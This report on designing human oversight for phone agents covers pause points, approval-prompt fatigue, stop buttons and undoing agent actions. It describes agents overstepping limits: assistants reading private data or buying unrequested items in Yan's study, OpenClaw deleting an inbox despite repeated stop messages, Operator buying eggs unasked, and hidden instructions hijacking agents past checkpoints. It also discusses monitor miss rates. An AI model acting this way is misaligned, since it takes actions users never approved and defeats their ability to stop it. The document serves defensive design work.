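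The figures for Operator are also a useful but loose check on Google's lists, which set out when Gemini should stop. In the test, Operator, which is made by another company, missed about four in ten of the needed pauses. But the test was about unclear choices on websites in 2025, and an agent may well recognise a checkout page more reliably than it recognises that a user might care about flavour.

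Ten other blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and a simpler agent for shopping, calendar and document tasks. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and made more choices that matched their preferences (4.0 against 3.0). They also took longer with Morae, 129 seconds against 87, but all ten preferred it. Morae's advantage can't be attributed to pausing alone, because it also marked its actions with sounds, such as a click when it pressed a button, and worked with their screen readers. Operator showed pictures of a remote browser, which a screen reader can't read.

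A sighted phone user whose agent works on a virtual display is in a similar position to these participants, because she hasn't seen the page with the three flavours either.

### How to show the choice

When Morae pauses, it shows a small form, with buttons for choosing a flavour or a field for a missing date. The phone agent in *AgentLens* (2026) works in the background on a virtual display. When it needs the user, it chooses an overlay to suit the task and shows it on top of the user's current app. The overlay can be the target app's full screen, part of that screen, or an interface generated for the task. Preliminary studies had found that users liked the agent to work in the background and appear briefly on screen, but that the best display varied by task.

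In a controlled study, 18 of 21 participants (85.7%) preferred AgentLens. It scored 1.94 on a standard usability questionnaire that runs from 1, the best score, to 7. Participants rated their intention to adopt it at 6.43 out of 7. These results show that people liked the overlays, but not whether they caught more of the agent's mistakes.

A user approving an order can catch mistakes more easily on the grocer's own page than on a card the agent generates, because the agent could leave out the delivery fee. A generated card is convenient for smaller choices, such as which brand of eggs to buy. A cropped piece of the grocer's page would be enough for approval only if it included the total and the address.

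### Where handovers go wrong

An agent can hand back a task without giving the user the context they need. *Sidekick* surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and interviewed three experts on computer-use agents, and found that people who came back to a task after a long wait often had to scroll through logs or chats to work out what had happened. The desktop agent built on these findings plays a short summary with pictures when the user returns, and stays paused until the summary ends. In a test with 30 people who did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet, this system reduced errors more than text updates did.

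A summary has to be accurate to be useful, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) notes that what agents report as complete often differs from what the app shows. The 484 "completed" tasks in the Morae study are an example. For the grocery order, the summary could take the items, total and address from the cart itself rather than from the agent's record of adding them.

Needless requests are a failure too. Google says Gemini may mistakenly ask the user to take over a step that it can normally do. Each such request takes the user a few seconds, and after too many she learns to approve without reading. The desktop agent in *Sidekick* has a sensible trigger for asking that doesn't rely on the agent's own confidence. A second model compares the screen before and after every action, and the system pauses the agent after more than eight errors in a row.

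Passing a commit point without asking is worse, because handing control back afterwards can't undo it. *OS-Kairos* (2025) calls this tendency over-execution and traces it to unclear instructions, unexpected interruptions and hijacks such as pop-ups. Better judgement by the agent helps with the first two, but the phone or the shop needs to enforce the stop against a hijack. Android's code, as copied by e Foundation, already includes a callback that reports when a secure window appears on a virtual device. If grocers marked their payment pages as secure, Android could use the callback to freeze the agent's input there and alert the user, regardless of the agent's judgement.

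Finally, the user may not answer. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without a user study, proposes holding a question that can wait until the user returns to the task, and signalling more strongly when waiting would cause problems. Its desktop prototype shows the question at the edge of the screen without taking over the keyboard, and leaves it there until she reads or dismisses it. The agent has to treat an unanswered confirmation as a no, even when she is away and the delivery slot is about to go. It can choose the eggs if she has said that any brand will do, but it can't infer from her silence that she wants to pay.

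### A table for deciding

The designer can decide whether to hand a step back to the user by asking whether it involves a secret, whether the user can undo it, and how much harm a mistake would do. The question about secrets comes first because a yes is enough reason to hand the step back, whatever the other answers.

| Secret involved? | Can she undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Who acts | Example |
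|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | The user, with screenshots off | Typing a password or card number |
| No | Yes | Low | The agent, without asking | Adding eggs to the cart |
| No | Yes | High | The agent, after a yes | Changing the delivery address before ordering |
| No | No | Low | The agent, after a yes | Telling the courier to ring the bell |
| No | No | High | The user, on the app's own screen | Placing the order |

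These rows reproduce most of Google's division. Creating an account belongs in the first row if it involves a new password. If it doesn't, the user may still have to accept terms, which is a reason to leave account creation to her.

Whether a user can undo an agent's action can depend on how soon she notices it. She can easily correct a changed address until the order goes out, for example, but only if she knows that it changed. The agent should therefore ask her before taking a step that she could undo but is unlikely to notice.

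Choices of taste need a separate test, since buying the wrong eggs costs little and can be undone. The agent should ask when the options differ in a way the user would probably care about and her request doesn't settle which to choose. Morae's questions are a reasonable start, though the agent could ask several of them together in one pause before checkout.

Peng and colleagues suggest replacing the simple choice between pausing and proceeding with a score for each step, based on the agent's uncertainty and the user's own sensitivity. Payment dialogs would have a lower threshold for pausing. This scoring would suit matters of taste. One participant was happy to let the agent proceed but thought that others would want more pauses. The score is a poor safeguard for payments, because an agent that has accepted a hidden instruction to place an order may be quite certain. Users could adjust how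 often the agent asks about eggs, while the first and last rows of the table stay fixed.

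## Approval prompts and why users stop reading them

A confirmation protects the user only if she reads it before she agrees. She will probably read the first question about changing her delivery address, but by the fiftieth question about groceries, she may tap "Yes" without looking. This habituation is also called consent fatigue, and researchers studied it in warnings and app permissions long before phones had agents.

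### What Android users took in from permission requests

Until 2015, Android showed a list of permissions before each installation, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 other people install apps on their own phones. About 17% in each group looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people in the lab whose attention the researchers could judge, 10 didn't know the list existed. Another 10 knew about it but didn't look, and three of them said they used to look but had stopped.

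Few people understood the list either. In a survey, 8 of 302 respondents (3%) answered all three questions about permissions correctly. The marking was strict, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option. The wording also misled people. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and respondents were almost as likely to think it let an app charge their credit card as to know what it did.

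Android now asks for a permission in a short dialog when an app needs it. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,559 smartphone users, interviewed 20 and collected the permission settings of 4,636 Android users. Only 6.1% of respondents who saw the dialogs could work out everything the permissions allowed. For example, a dialog about making and managing phone calls didn't mention that the app could also read the phone's unique ID.

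Even a careful reader can't find information that the dialog leaves out, so habituation doesn't explain this second failure. A prompt to let Gemini use Blinkit has the same gap if it doesn't mention the saved card and home address in the app. Shen and colleagues also tested extra information, and people found it most helpful to know whether an app would use the permission in the background and least helpful to know how many others had agreed. Messages about an app's drawbacks were more likely to affect decisions than messages about its good points. An agent's prompt should therefore say how the step could harm the user.

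### How the response fades

People's response to a warning starts to fade almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people over five days, scanning their brains and tracking their eyes as they saw each warning four times a day. The participants' responses weakened within each day and across the week, recovering only partly overnight.

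Brain scans don't show whether people act on a warning, so the team also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, the students installed three apps of their choice on their own phones from an app store the researchers had built. The store showed a list of permissions before each installation. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and they knew they could lose course credit for recommending too many risky apps.

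At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%. They saw only about five warnings each weekday, and more than a third were for risky apps, so they had good reason to keep reading them.

Impatience may have caused some of the decline, since a student who refused an app had to find another. But a second group, who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, still refused 76% at the end, 21 percentage points more than the first group. Refusing an app was just as much trouble for them, so the gap suggests that much of the decline came from a loss of attention.

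*The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even if people can tell the two apart. If an agent's confirmation prompt looks like the notifications a user swipes away all day, she may therefore already be habituated to it the first time she sees it.

### What developers approve

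Some of the largest published figures on agents come from programming. Claude Code is the AI company Anthropic's agent for writing software and running commands on a developer's computer. By default, it asked users before every command and every file change when Anthropic launched an automatic alternative in March 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The figure was 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

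Anthropic also had a research vendor test whether people notice a bad request. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

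These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real code or a phone user with a real bank card. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it allowed for this. The company published the figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own product. Still, the overall rate is so low that correcting for these problems is unlikely to make it good.

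Users who tire of prompts also switch them off. Among Claude Code users, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Phone users can do something similar with Gemini's "Always allow", and adding prompts for safety may lead more of them to choose it.

### Whether a high approval rate means carelessness

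The approval rate doesn't show whether users read the requests. If 97 of an agent's 100 requests are sound, a user who reads each one carefully will approve 97, and so will a user who reads none and refuses three at random. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect better requests, less reading or a different way of counting.

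The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. Developers see fewer plans than single commands, and each plan gives them more to disagree with. Both differences could explain the higher rejection rate, and both are reasons to show a phone user one plan for the whole grocery order instead of asking about each tap.

To find out whether users read prompts, an evaluator has to compare how they respond to sound and unsound requests. The planted command was a test of this kind. An evaluator could also ask users for their reasons just after they decide, since someone who can't say what she has just approved probably didn't read the prompt. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) used this method with 1,719 Android users over 30 days.

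### Eighteen actions in one simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested prompts on everyday tasks like those a phone agent does. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

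Yan divided the participants between three designs:

- In the first, they approved or refused every action.
- In the second, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest.
- In the third, they wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Rules written beforehand |
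|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach that went through | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, they blocked 20 percentage points less than prompting for approval of every action, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 32 points. The gap between the rules and the model was smaller, and could be due to chance after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The rules also did not clearly save time, because participants first had to write them.

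In the second design, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to users for approval, and users approved almost half of them. These participants knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, but they were no stricter than people who had to approve every action.

Participants who were asked to approve each action did read at least some of the prompts, since they allowed 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of the overreach. They refused far more than the testers in Anthropic's study, and differences between the two set-ups could explain why. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third deserved a refusal, and turning down something like an unwanted lounge pass gives a person a reason to read the next prompt.

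Some participants probably thought about the actions before approving them. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. Many of them may have thought the call was a good idea. The simulation also didn't put participants' real money or privacy at risk, so they may be more careful with their own accounts.

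### Rules that leave the question open

The rules failed mainly because participants rarely used them to allow or block actions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through.

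Part of that difference comes from who saw the prompts. Someone who chose "never" for private information wasn't asked about her bank transactions, so the people most opposed weren't counted. This can't explain all of the difference, because the rules did worse even when the automatic refusals were included.

Before the day began, Yan asked all participants about similar examples. Where they had answered "never" and then set the rule to "ask", they approved 24 of 56 overreach actions. The experiment doesn't show why, but they may have felt that a rule already protected them, or they may have changed their minds when they saw a specific request.

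Another weakness is that Yan assigned people to groups at random only at first, then put all later recruits in the group with rules. The result was much the same among the 94 people who took part before that change.

The "ask" option is a problem for designers because it only postpones the decision until the user is busy and inclined to agree, even though it looks like a cautious compromise. Yan suggests showing the user, while she sets the rule, how often it would interrupt her and with what questions. The categories were also broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. A rule such as "never spend more than $40, and only in the grocery app" would be easier to commit to, though Yan didn't test narrower rules.

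However, broad categories don't explain every choice of "ask". The tasks required none of the private information that the assistant tried to read, so "never" wouldn't have interfered with them, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Participants couldn't have known this in advance, but a phone maker can see what tasks need. It could set "never" as the default for reading messages during a grocery order and let the user change it.

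### Sending fewer prompts

Vance and colleagues review two experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that suggest people pay less attention to a dialog the more often they see it. In the first, people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed at once when its contents changed. In the second, showing a dialog more often cut the share who noticed a change to a third. In Vance and colleagues' own field experiment, the odds that a student refused a risky app roughly doubled after a break of at least a day.

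A system can show fewer approval prompts by letting a model approve routine steps. Anthropic's automatic mode does this, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. It is less reliable when an agent goes too far while trying to complete its task. According to Anthropic, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. The company advised against using the mode in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

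The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read, so a persuasive agent or a hidden instruction cannot easily influence its decision. This method would be hard to apply to Computer Control, because the checking model would need the screen to interpret the agent's taps, and a dishonest seller could hide an instruction there. It suits AppFunctions better, since each call names its function.

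For steps that can be undone, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The user then has to act only when she objects. But if she is reading her email and misses the countdown, the step goes ahead, so a countdown is a poor way to approve a payment.

### Changing how a prompt looks

In the field experiment, the researchers prepared 16 versions of the warning, half of them animated, and gave each student a new set of four every four days. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. All the students whose warnings changed said afterwards that they had noticed.

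A designer can apply the same idea to an agent by reserving the varied, striking prompts for steps that matter. Asking the user to respond in a different way should also help, because *The Fog of Warnings* found that a distinct look or mode of interaction reduces the carry-over from ordinary notifications. To approve a grocery order, for example, the user might have to pick the correct total from three amounts, which she can't do without reading the page as she could if she only had to tap "Yes". Nobody seems to have tested this for phone agents. If such a prompt appeared ten times a day, people would look for a way to turn it off.

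### A prompt budget for one month

Keeping prompts for commit points uses both remedies, since the user sees fewer questions and each one matters more. The drawback is that nobody asks her about the other steps. The following example, with assumed figures, shows when the trade is worthwhile:

- The user gives the agent three tasks a day for 30 days.
- One design asks at eight steps in each task, and the other asks only at the commit point.
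- Out of every 100 harmful actions, 60 happen at commit points and 40 at other steps, spread evenly over the month.
- Only the user can answer a prompt, and she catches a harmful action if she reads the prompt for it.

We model her attention on the results of Vance and colleagues' field experiment. When warnings always looked the same, the odds that a student refused a risky app started at about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Each further warning reduced the odds by about 2.7%, which would lower the probability to 68% after 50 prompts and 35% after 100. We assume the probability never falls below 5%, the rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts.

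| (all figures follow from the assumptions) | Asks at every step | Asks only at commit points |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a day | 24 | 3 |
| Prompts in 30 days | 720 | 90 |
| Caught on day 1, out of 100 harmful actions | 85 | 53 |
| Caught on day 4, out of 100 | 46 | 52 |
| Caught on day 10, out of 100 | 5 | 47 |
| Caught on day 30, out of 100 | 5 | 26 |
| Caught over the whole month, out of 100 | 15 | 41 |

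Asking for approval at every step works better for the first three days, while the user still reads the prompts. By day 8 her attention has fallen to the minimum, and from then on she approves nearly everything. A team that tested both designs for only one afternoon would therefore choose asking at every step, even though it is the worse design over longer use.

The advantage of asking only at commit points depends on where the harm happens. Over the month, the user reads 69% of the prompts in that design and 15% in the other, so asking only at commit points catches more harmful actions if at least 22% of them happen there. That share might be lower for an agent that mostly reads private documents and rarely buys or sends anything.

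The two designs also differ in how much time they take. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each prompt when they approved every action. At that speed, 720 prompts a month take 96 minutes and 90 take 12. A user who no longer reads the prompts will spend less time on them, but they will hardly protect her.

The curve is the weakest part of the example. The students saw about 70 warnings each, so the curve is a guess beyond that point. The calculation also leaves out the recovery after a break, so someone who uses an agent only at weekends would stay more attentive than the table suggests. Harmful requests were common in the field experiment. If they are rare, as they should be with a good agent, attention may fall faster because reading a prompt would hardly ever reveal a harmful request.

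Even at three prompts a day, the number caught falls from 53 to 26 over the month. Changing the look of the prompts would help, as it did in the field experiment, where it slowed the fall in the odds from about 2.7% to 1.2% per warning. At that slower rate, the design that asks at commit points would still catch 44 out of 100 on day 30, and 49 over the month. The design that asks at every step would catch 27 instead of 15.

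The user can still catch some of the 40 harmful actions at other steps when she reaches the commit point, such as adding twelve cartons of eggs, if the prompt shows the whole cart. But the checkout page won't show that the agent read her private messages along the way, and a prompt at that point comes too late. Only a limit on which apps the agent can open, or a rule set to "never", would have prevented it from reading them.

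## Building a stop control that works with one tap

A user who opens the live view and finds twelve cartons of eggs in her cart needs to stop the agent before it adds anything else. One tap should be enough, but the phone, the assistant and the cloud must then each shut something down. The order matters because the agent can keep acting until the right part has stopped.

### The order of events after the tap

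1. Android discards any further taps, swipes and text from the agent.
2. Android closes the session and its virtual display, so the agent can no longer see the app.
3. The assistant cancels its request to the cloud model, which may still be choosing the next action.
4. The assistant deletes queued steps and scheduled jobs, and stops any other agents it started for the task.
5. The phone asks the user whether she also wants to withdraw the agent's permission.
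6. The phone shows her what the agent had done.

Blocking the input comes first because it is quick and protects the grocery app while the slower steps run. Any question to the user has to wait until the agent can't act. If the phone showed an "Are you sure?" dialog before step 1, the agent could keep tapping while she read it. She may lose some progress if she stops the agent by accident, but that is usually much less harmful than a wrong order. None of these steps reverses what the agent has already done in the app.

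The user can also stop the agent in the middle of an action. According to utzcoz, Android carries out an agent's swipe as a series of small movements lasting about half a second. Some apps use a slider to confirm a payment, so Android should cancel an unfinished swipe rather than complete it. The agent can also have Android press Enter after typing text, which might send the message in a chat with the courier. Android should drop the Enter if the user stops the agent first.

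### What Android does and what it leaves to the assistant

Android can do the first two steps together. In e Foundation's copy of the code, closing a session shuts down its virtual device, including the display, touchscreen and keyboard. Android then removes the session from its list and notifies the assistant. According to a comment in that code, closing a session twice does no harm, so a user can safely tap "Stop" several times.

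Usually the assistant requests the closure, but if its process dies, Android runs the same closing routine itself. So on phones that show a Stop button for the assistant in the list of background apps, that button can end a session too.

The assistant is responsible for cancelling the cloud request. Google's instructions for stopping Gemini don't cover what happens to the request on Google's servers. A late answer with an instruction to tap "Pay now" can't cause a tap in the grocery app, because the touchscreen is already gone. But it could still lead the assistant to call a function in another app or request a new session, which Android would open without asking if the user had chosen "Always allow". The assistant therefore has to mark the task as cancelled and discard any answer that arrives later.

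A stop button that only closes the Computer Control session would leave an AppFunctions call running, so AppFunctions needs a separate cancellation. According to utzcoz, an agent can send a cancellation signal for a function call, and Android disconnects from the target app after five seconds by default if the call hasn't finished. Android also cancels the call if the agent's process dies. But the target app does the work, so it may have sent a message before the signal reaches it.

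To withdraw Gemini's permission, the user opens the Gemini app and taps the menu, her profile picture, "Settings", "Screen automation" and "Do not allow". This may not end a session that is already running, since utzcoz describes Android checking the stored answer only when an assistant requests a session. She should therefore stop the task before changing the setting. A button marked "Don't let Gemini use this app again", shown after every stop, would save her from having to find the setting.

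### Stop, pause and takeover

| | Can the agent act? | What happens to the session | How the task can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | No | It closes | The user makes a new request, and consents again unless she chose "Always allow" |
| Pause | Not until it resumes | It stays open | The user lets the agent resume |
| Takeover | It shouldn't while she is working | It may stay open | She finishes the task or gives control back |

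A paused agent looks much like a stopped one because the screen no longer changes. The Computer Control operations that utzcoz lists include closing a session and handing over apps, but not pausing. An assistant pauses by sending no input, and nothing in that list would prevent it from starting again. A button that only pauses the assistant this way isn't a stop control, even if it's labeled "Stop".

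When a user takes over and the assistant moves the app to her own screen, the agent's session may stay open, because utzcoz doesn't list this move among the events that close a session. A user who takes over because she no longer trusts the agent should also stop the task.

A pause is still useful for a user who isn't sure whether something is wrong. Android could freeze the agent's input at her first tap and then offer "Continue", "Take control" and "Stop". If she didn't answer within a few minutes, the session would close.

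### The inbox an agent kept deleting

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that she had been unable to use her phone to stop an AI agent. The agent, OpenClaw, was an open-source program that ran on her Mac mini and took her instructions by chat. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting them.

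A screenshot on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison shows the times of her messages:

- At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing.
- At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that".
- At 6:02 she wrote "Stop don't do anything".
- At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept going. Yue later wrote to it that she couldn't get it to stop until she had "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it had deleted hundreds of emails by then. Yue said that her inbox had filled the agent's working memory, and that the agent lost her instruction to wait when it compressed the earlier conversation to make room.

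OpenClaw did have a stop command that bypassed the model, but Yue didn't use the right words. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the program had recognised only "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", and only when one of them was the whole message. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* noted that she never sent "stop" by itself. Her messages presumably went to the model as ordinary text, and the model carried on.

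The change added many phrases, including the last two that Yue had typed, but OpenClaw still treated "do not do that" as ordinary text. Its current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, now lists that phrase but no longer lists "wait". The developers can keep adding phrases, but someone watching her emails disappear is unlikely to check which ones work, and with a button she doesn't need to.

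OpenClaw's stop command handles much of step 4. It aborts the current run, clears queued messages, stops any agents that the run started and reports how many it stopped. It doesn't end background processes. According to the help page, users should ask the agent to end those, so stopping them still depends on the agent following that request. If Yue's agent had been deleting emails through such a process, even a plain "stop" might not have stopped the deletions.

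The account is based on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that it wasn't real, though the old list of six words is consistent with it. OpenClaw also ran on a computer, and the phone only sent messages, so the case is better evidence about typed stop commands than about a phone agent's buttons.

### Gemini's buttons and Android's own

Gemini gives the user two documented ways to stop a task without opening the live view. She can tap "Stop task" in the live update notification, or tap "Stop response" and then "Stop task" in the chat.

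The notification is better for someone who is reading her email, because she can reach it without returning to the chat and needs only one tap once she sees it. The first label in the chat route, "Stop response", is also confusing, because it could mean that Gemini will stop writing its reply but continue with the groceries. Google doesn't explain whether the first tap stops anything. An evaluator can find out by tapping only "Stop response" and watching the live view. If the agent continues, a user who puts her phone away after the first tap will leave it running.

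Both routes probably depend on the Gemini app to ask Android to close the session. If the app's ordinary code handles the tap, the request doesn't depend on the model's output, so a hidden instruction shouldn't be able to block it. But a bug could block it if the part of the app that handles buttons freezes while the part that runs the task keeps working. The process would still be alive, so nothing would prompt Android to close the session.

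The stop button in Android's launch warning closes the virtual device directly, so the user can stop a task without going through the assistant. 9to5Google found the warning's text in a test version of Android 16, including a button labeled "Stop task & open app" and a notice that the user may lose her progress. This wording is further evidence that her own tap on the grocer's icon triggers the warning.

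If the warning is active on her phone, a user whose Gemini app has frozen could try opening the grocery app to stop the agent. Few people would think of that, and she would have to know which app the agent was using. A system-drawn stop button on the activity indicator would be much easier to find.

A stop control built into Android would also cover agents whose makers haven't built one, provided they act through Android. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents from public information and emails with developers. Its *mobile agent* entry, on Alibaba's phone agent, records that there doesn't seem to be an option to stop the agent once it is running, though the researchers may have missed one.

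The advantage of a stop button in the chat is that the assistant has more information about the task than Android does. The assistant can cancel the cloud request, clear the queue and report how far it got. It can also stop work that runs entirely on a company's servers, where Android can't detect it. A stop button displayed by Android can't do these things alone, but it can end the agent's access to apps even when the assistant has failed.

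The stronger design is a system button that uses both. Android would block the input and close the session, then tell the assistant to cancel everything else. If the assistant didn't confirm within five seconds, Android would end its process. Ending the process could also interrupt something the user wanted, such as a spoken conversation with the assistant, but only after the assistant failed to respond. The buttons in Gemini's chat and notification could start the same sequence.

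### How many actions still go through

Even a perfect stop control does nothing until the user taps it. The following example estimates how much the agent can do before then.

According to utzcoz, Android signals that the screen has settled 2 seconds after a tap. An agent that waits for this signal can therefore tap at most once every 2 seconds, however fast its model is. We assume that a slower agent needs another 2 seconds to choose each action, so it taps every 4 seconds. We also assume that each agent makes its first wrong tap at second 0 and continues until the stop takes effect, which happens as soon as the user finishes tapping.

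| Situation (all times assumed) | Notice | Find | Tap | Total | Further actions, one every 2 seconds | Further actions, one every 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the live view | 2 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 3 s | 1 | 0 |
| Reading email, stops from the notification | 10 s | 4 s | 1 s | 15 s | 7 | 3 |
| Reading email, stops from the chat | 10 s | 5 s | 2 s | 17 s | 8 | 4 |
| Phone on the kitchen counter, stops from the notification | 60 s | 4 s | 1 s | 65 s | 32 | 16 |

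Returning to the chat and tapping a second time gives the agent time for only one more action. Noticing takes most of the time in every row. A designer who has already reduced the stop to one tap will therefore gain more from a better indicator than from a faster button.

Android could also freeze the agent's input as soon as the user pulls down the notification drawer, and release it if she closes the drawer without stopping the task. If she opens the drawer 1 second after noticing the mistake, the agent stops acting at second 11 instead of second 15. The fast agent then takes 5 further actions instead of 7, and the slow one 2 instead of 3. But the agent would also pause for a few seconds whenever she checked a message.

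These counts don't measure the harm. Seven taps might add seven unwanted items to a cart, or take the agent from the cart through checkout. In Yue's case, each of the agent's commands could delete many emails. The stop control is a reasonable defence against an agent that is slowly adding unwanted items, but the tap that places the order needs its own check beforehand.

The 2-second wait doesn't limit the agent's speed either, because it is a signal that the agent can ignore. utzcoz also notes that Google's developers marked it as temporary. If Android discarded any tap made less than 2 seconds after the previous one, designers could treat the counts in the table as upper limits for the times assumed.

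### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must enable the people overseeing such a system to intervene or to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate".

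A phone agent that orders groceries is unlikely to count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty could apply if a recruiter used a phone agent to filter job applications. The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

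Providers owe this duty to deployers, the organisations or people who use a system in their work. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who uses an agent to order her own groceries has no right to a stop button under this article.

For agents that do fall under it, a "safe state" may require more than a sudden halt. If a recruiter stops an agent halfway through sending rejections, for example, she needs to know which applicants have received one. The article sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't require a single tap, so a stop that takes two taps in a chat could comply.

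## What a stopped task leaves behind

Stopping a task doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Google warns that items may remain in the cart if the user doesn't complete an order, so if she stops Gemini with twelve cartons of eggs in her cart, they may still be there when she next opens the grocery app. Unwanted items in a cart are among the easiest leftovers to clear up.

### On the phone, in the account and out in the world

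On the phone itself, the agent may leave a half-written note to the courier, a changed setting, or a location permission that the grocery app gained during the task. The user can change settings and permissions back at any time. Drafts are less predictable, and she may lose one she wanted to keep. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a browser test in which reopening a closed tab could bring back text from a plain text box but lose text from a richer editor in the same browser.

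The stopped task also leaves a cart of groceries, a new delivery address and a reserved delivery slot in the user's account with the grocer. These appear on every device where she signs in, and deleting the app doesn't remove them. The address can do the most damage because she may not notice it until her next order goes to the wrong house.

The leftovers that are hardest to deal with involve other people and firms, such as a sent message, a dispatched driver or a charge. In 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. To let it search, he had signed in to grocery services that held his credit cards. Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs. According to the AI Incident Database, Operator took under 10 minutes to buy them and pay someone to deliver them. OpenAI told the Post that Operator had made a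 mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

### Why the phone can't restore the earlier state

Android controls the virtual display, the app's files and its permissions, but the grocer keeps the cart on its own servers. If Android copied the app's files before the session and restored them after a stop, the app would download the current cart from the grocer and show twelve cartons again.

Phone-agent researchers acknowledge this limit. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes an agent that recovers from errors by pressing Back, Close or Home, or by restarting a test task from its known starting point. It restores a full checkpoint (a saved copy of an earlier state) only on emulators, or simulated phones, that support this. The paper does not claim that the agent can restore an app on a physical phone after an outside effect, and its tests exclude purchases and messages.

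The agent in *MobileExplorer* (2026) tries out actions on a live phone and then has to return to the earlier screen. It first steps back and compares screenshots. If that fails, it goes to the home screen and replays its recorded steps. Both methods aim to restore the right screen, but the agent can't see the app's internal state. In a grocery app, replaying a tap on "Add to cart" could add the same item again.

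Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring something exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or agent undoing the change can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The changed delivery address meets all three conditions if the phone has kept the old address and no order has been placed. A placed order fails the last two, because the grocer has to cancel it and may already have sent someone to collect the eggs.

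Even an exact restoration can do harm if something else has changed since the saved copy was made. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased edits that someone had made after the agent's. Merging the versions kept those edits when they were in a separate paragraph and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Similarly, if the user's partner adds yogurt to a shared cart while the agent is working, restoring the old cart would delete the yogurt too, so it is safer to remove only the items the agent added, such as eggs.

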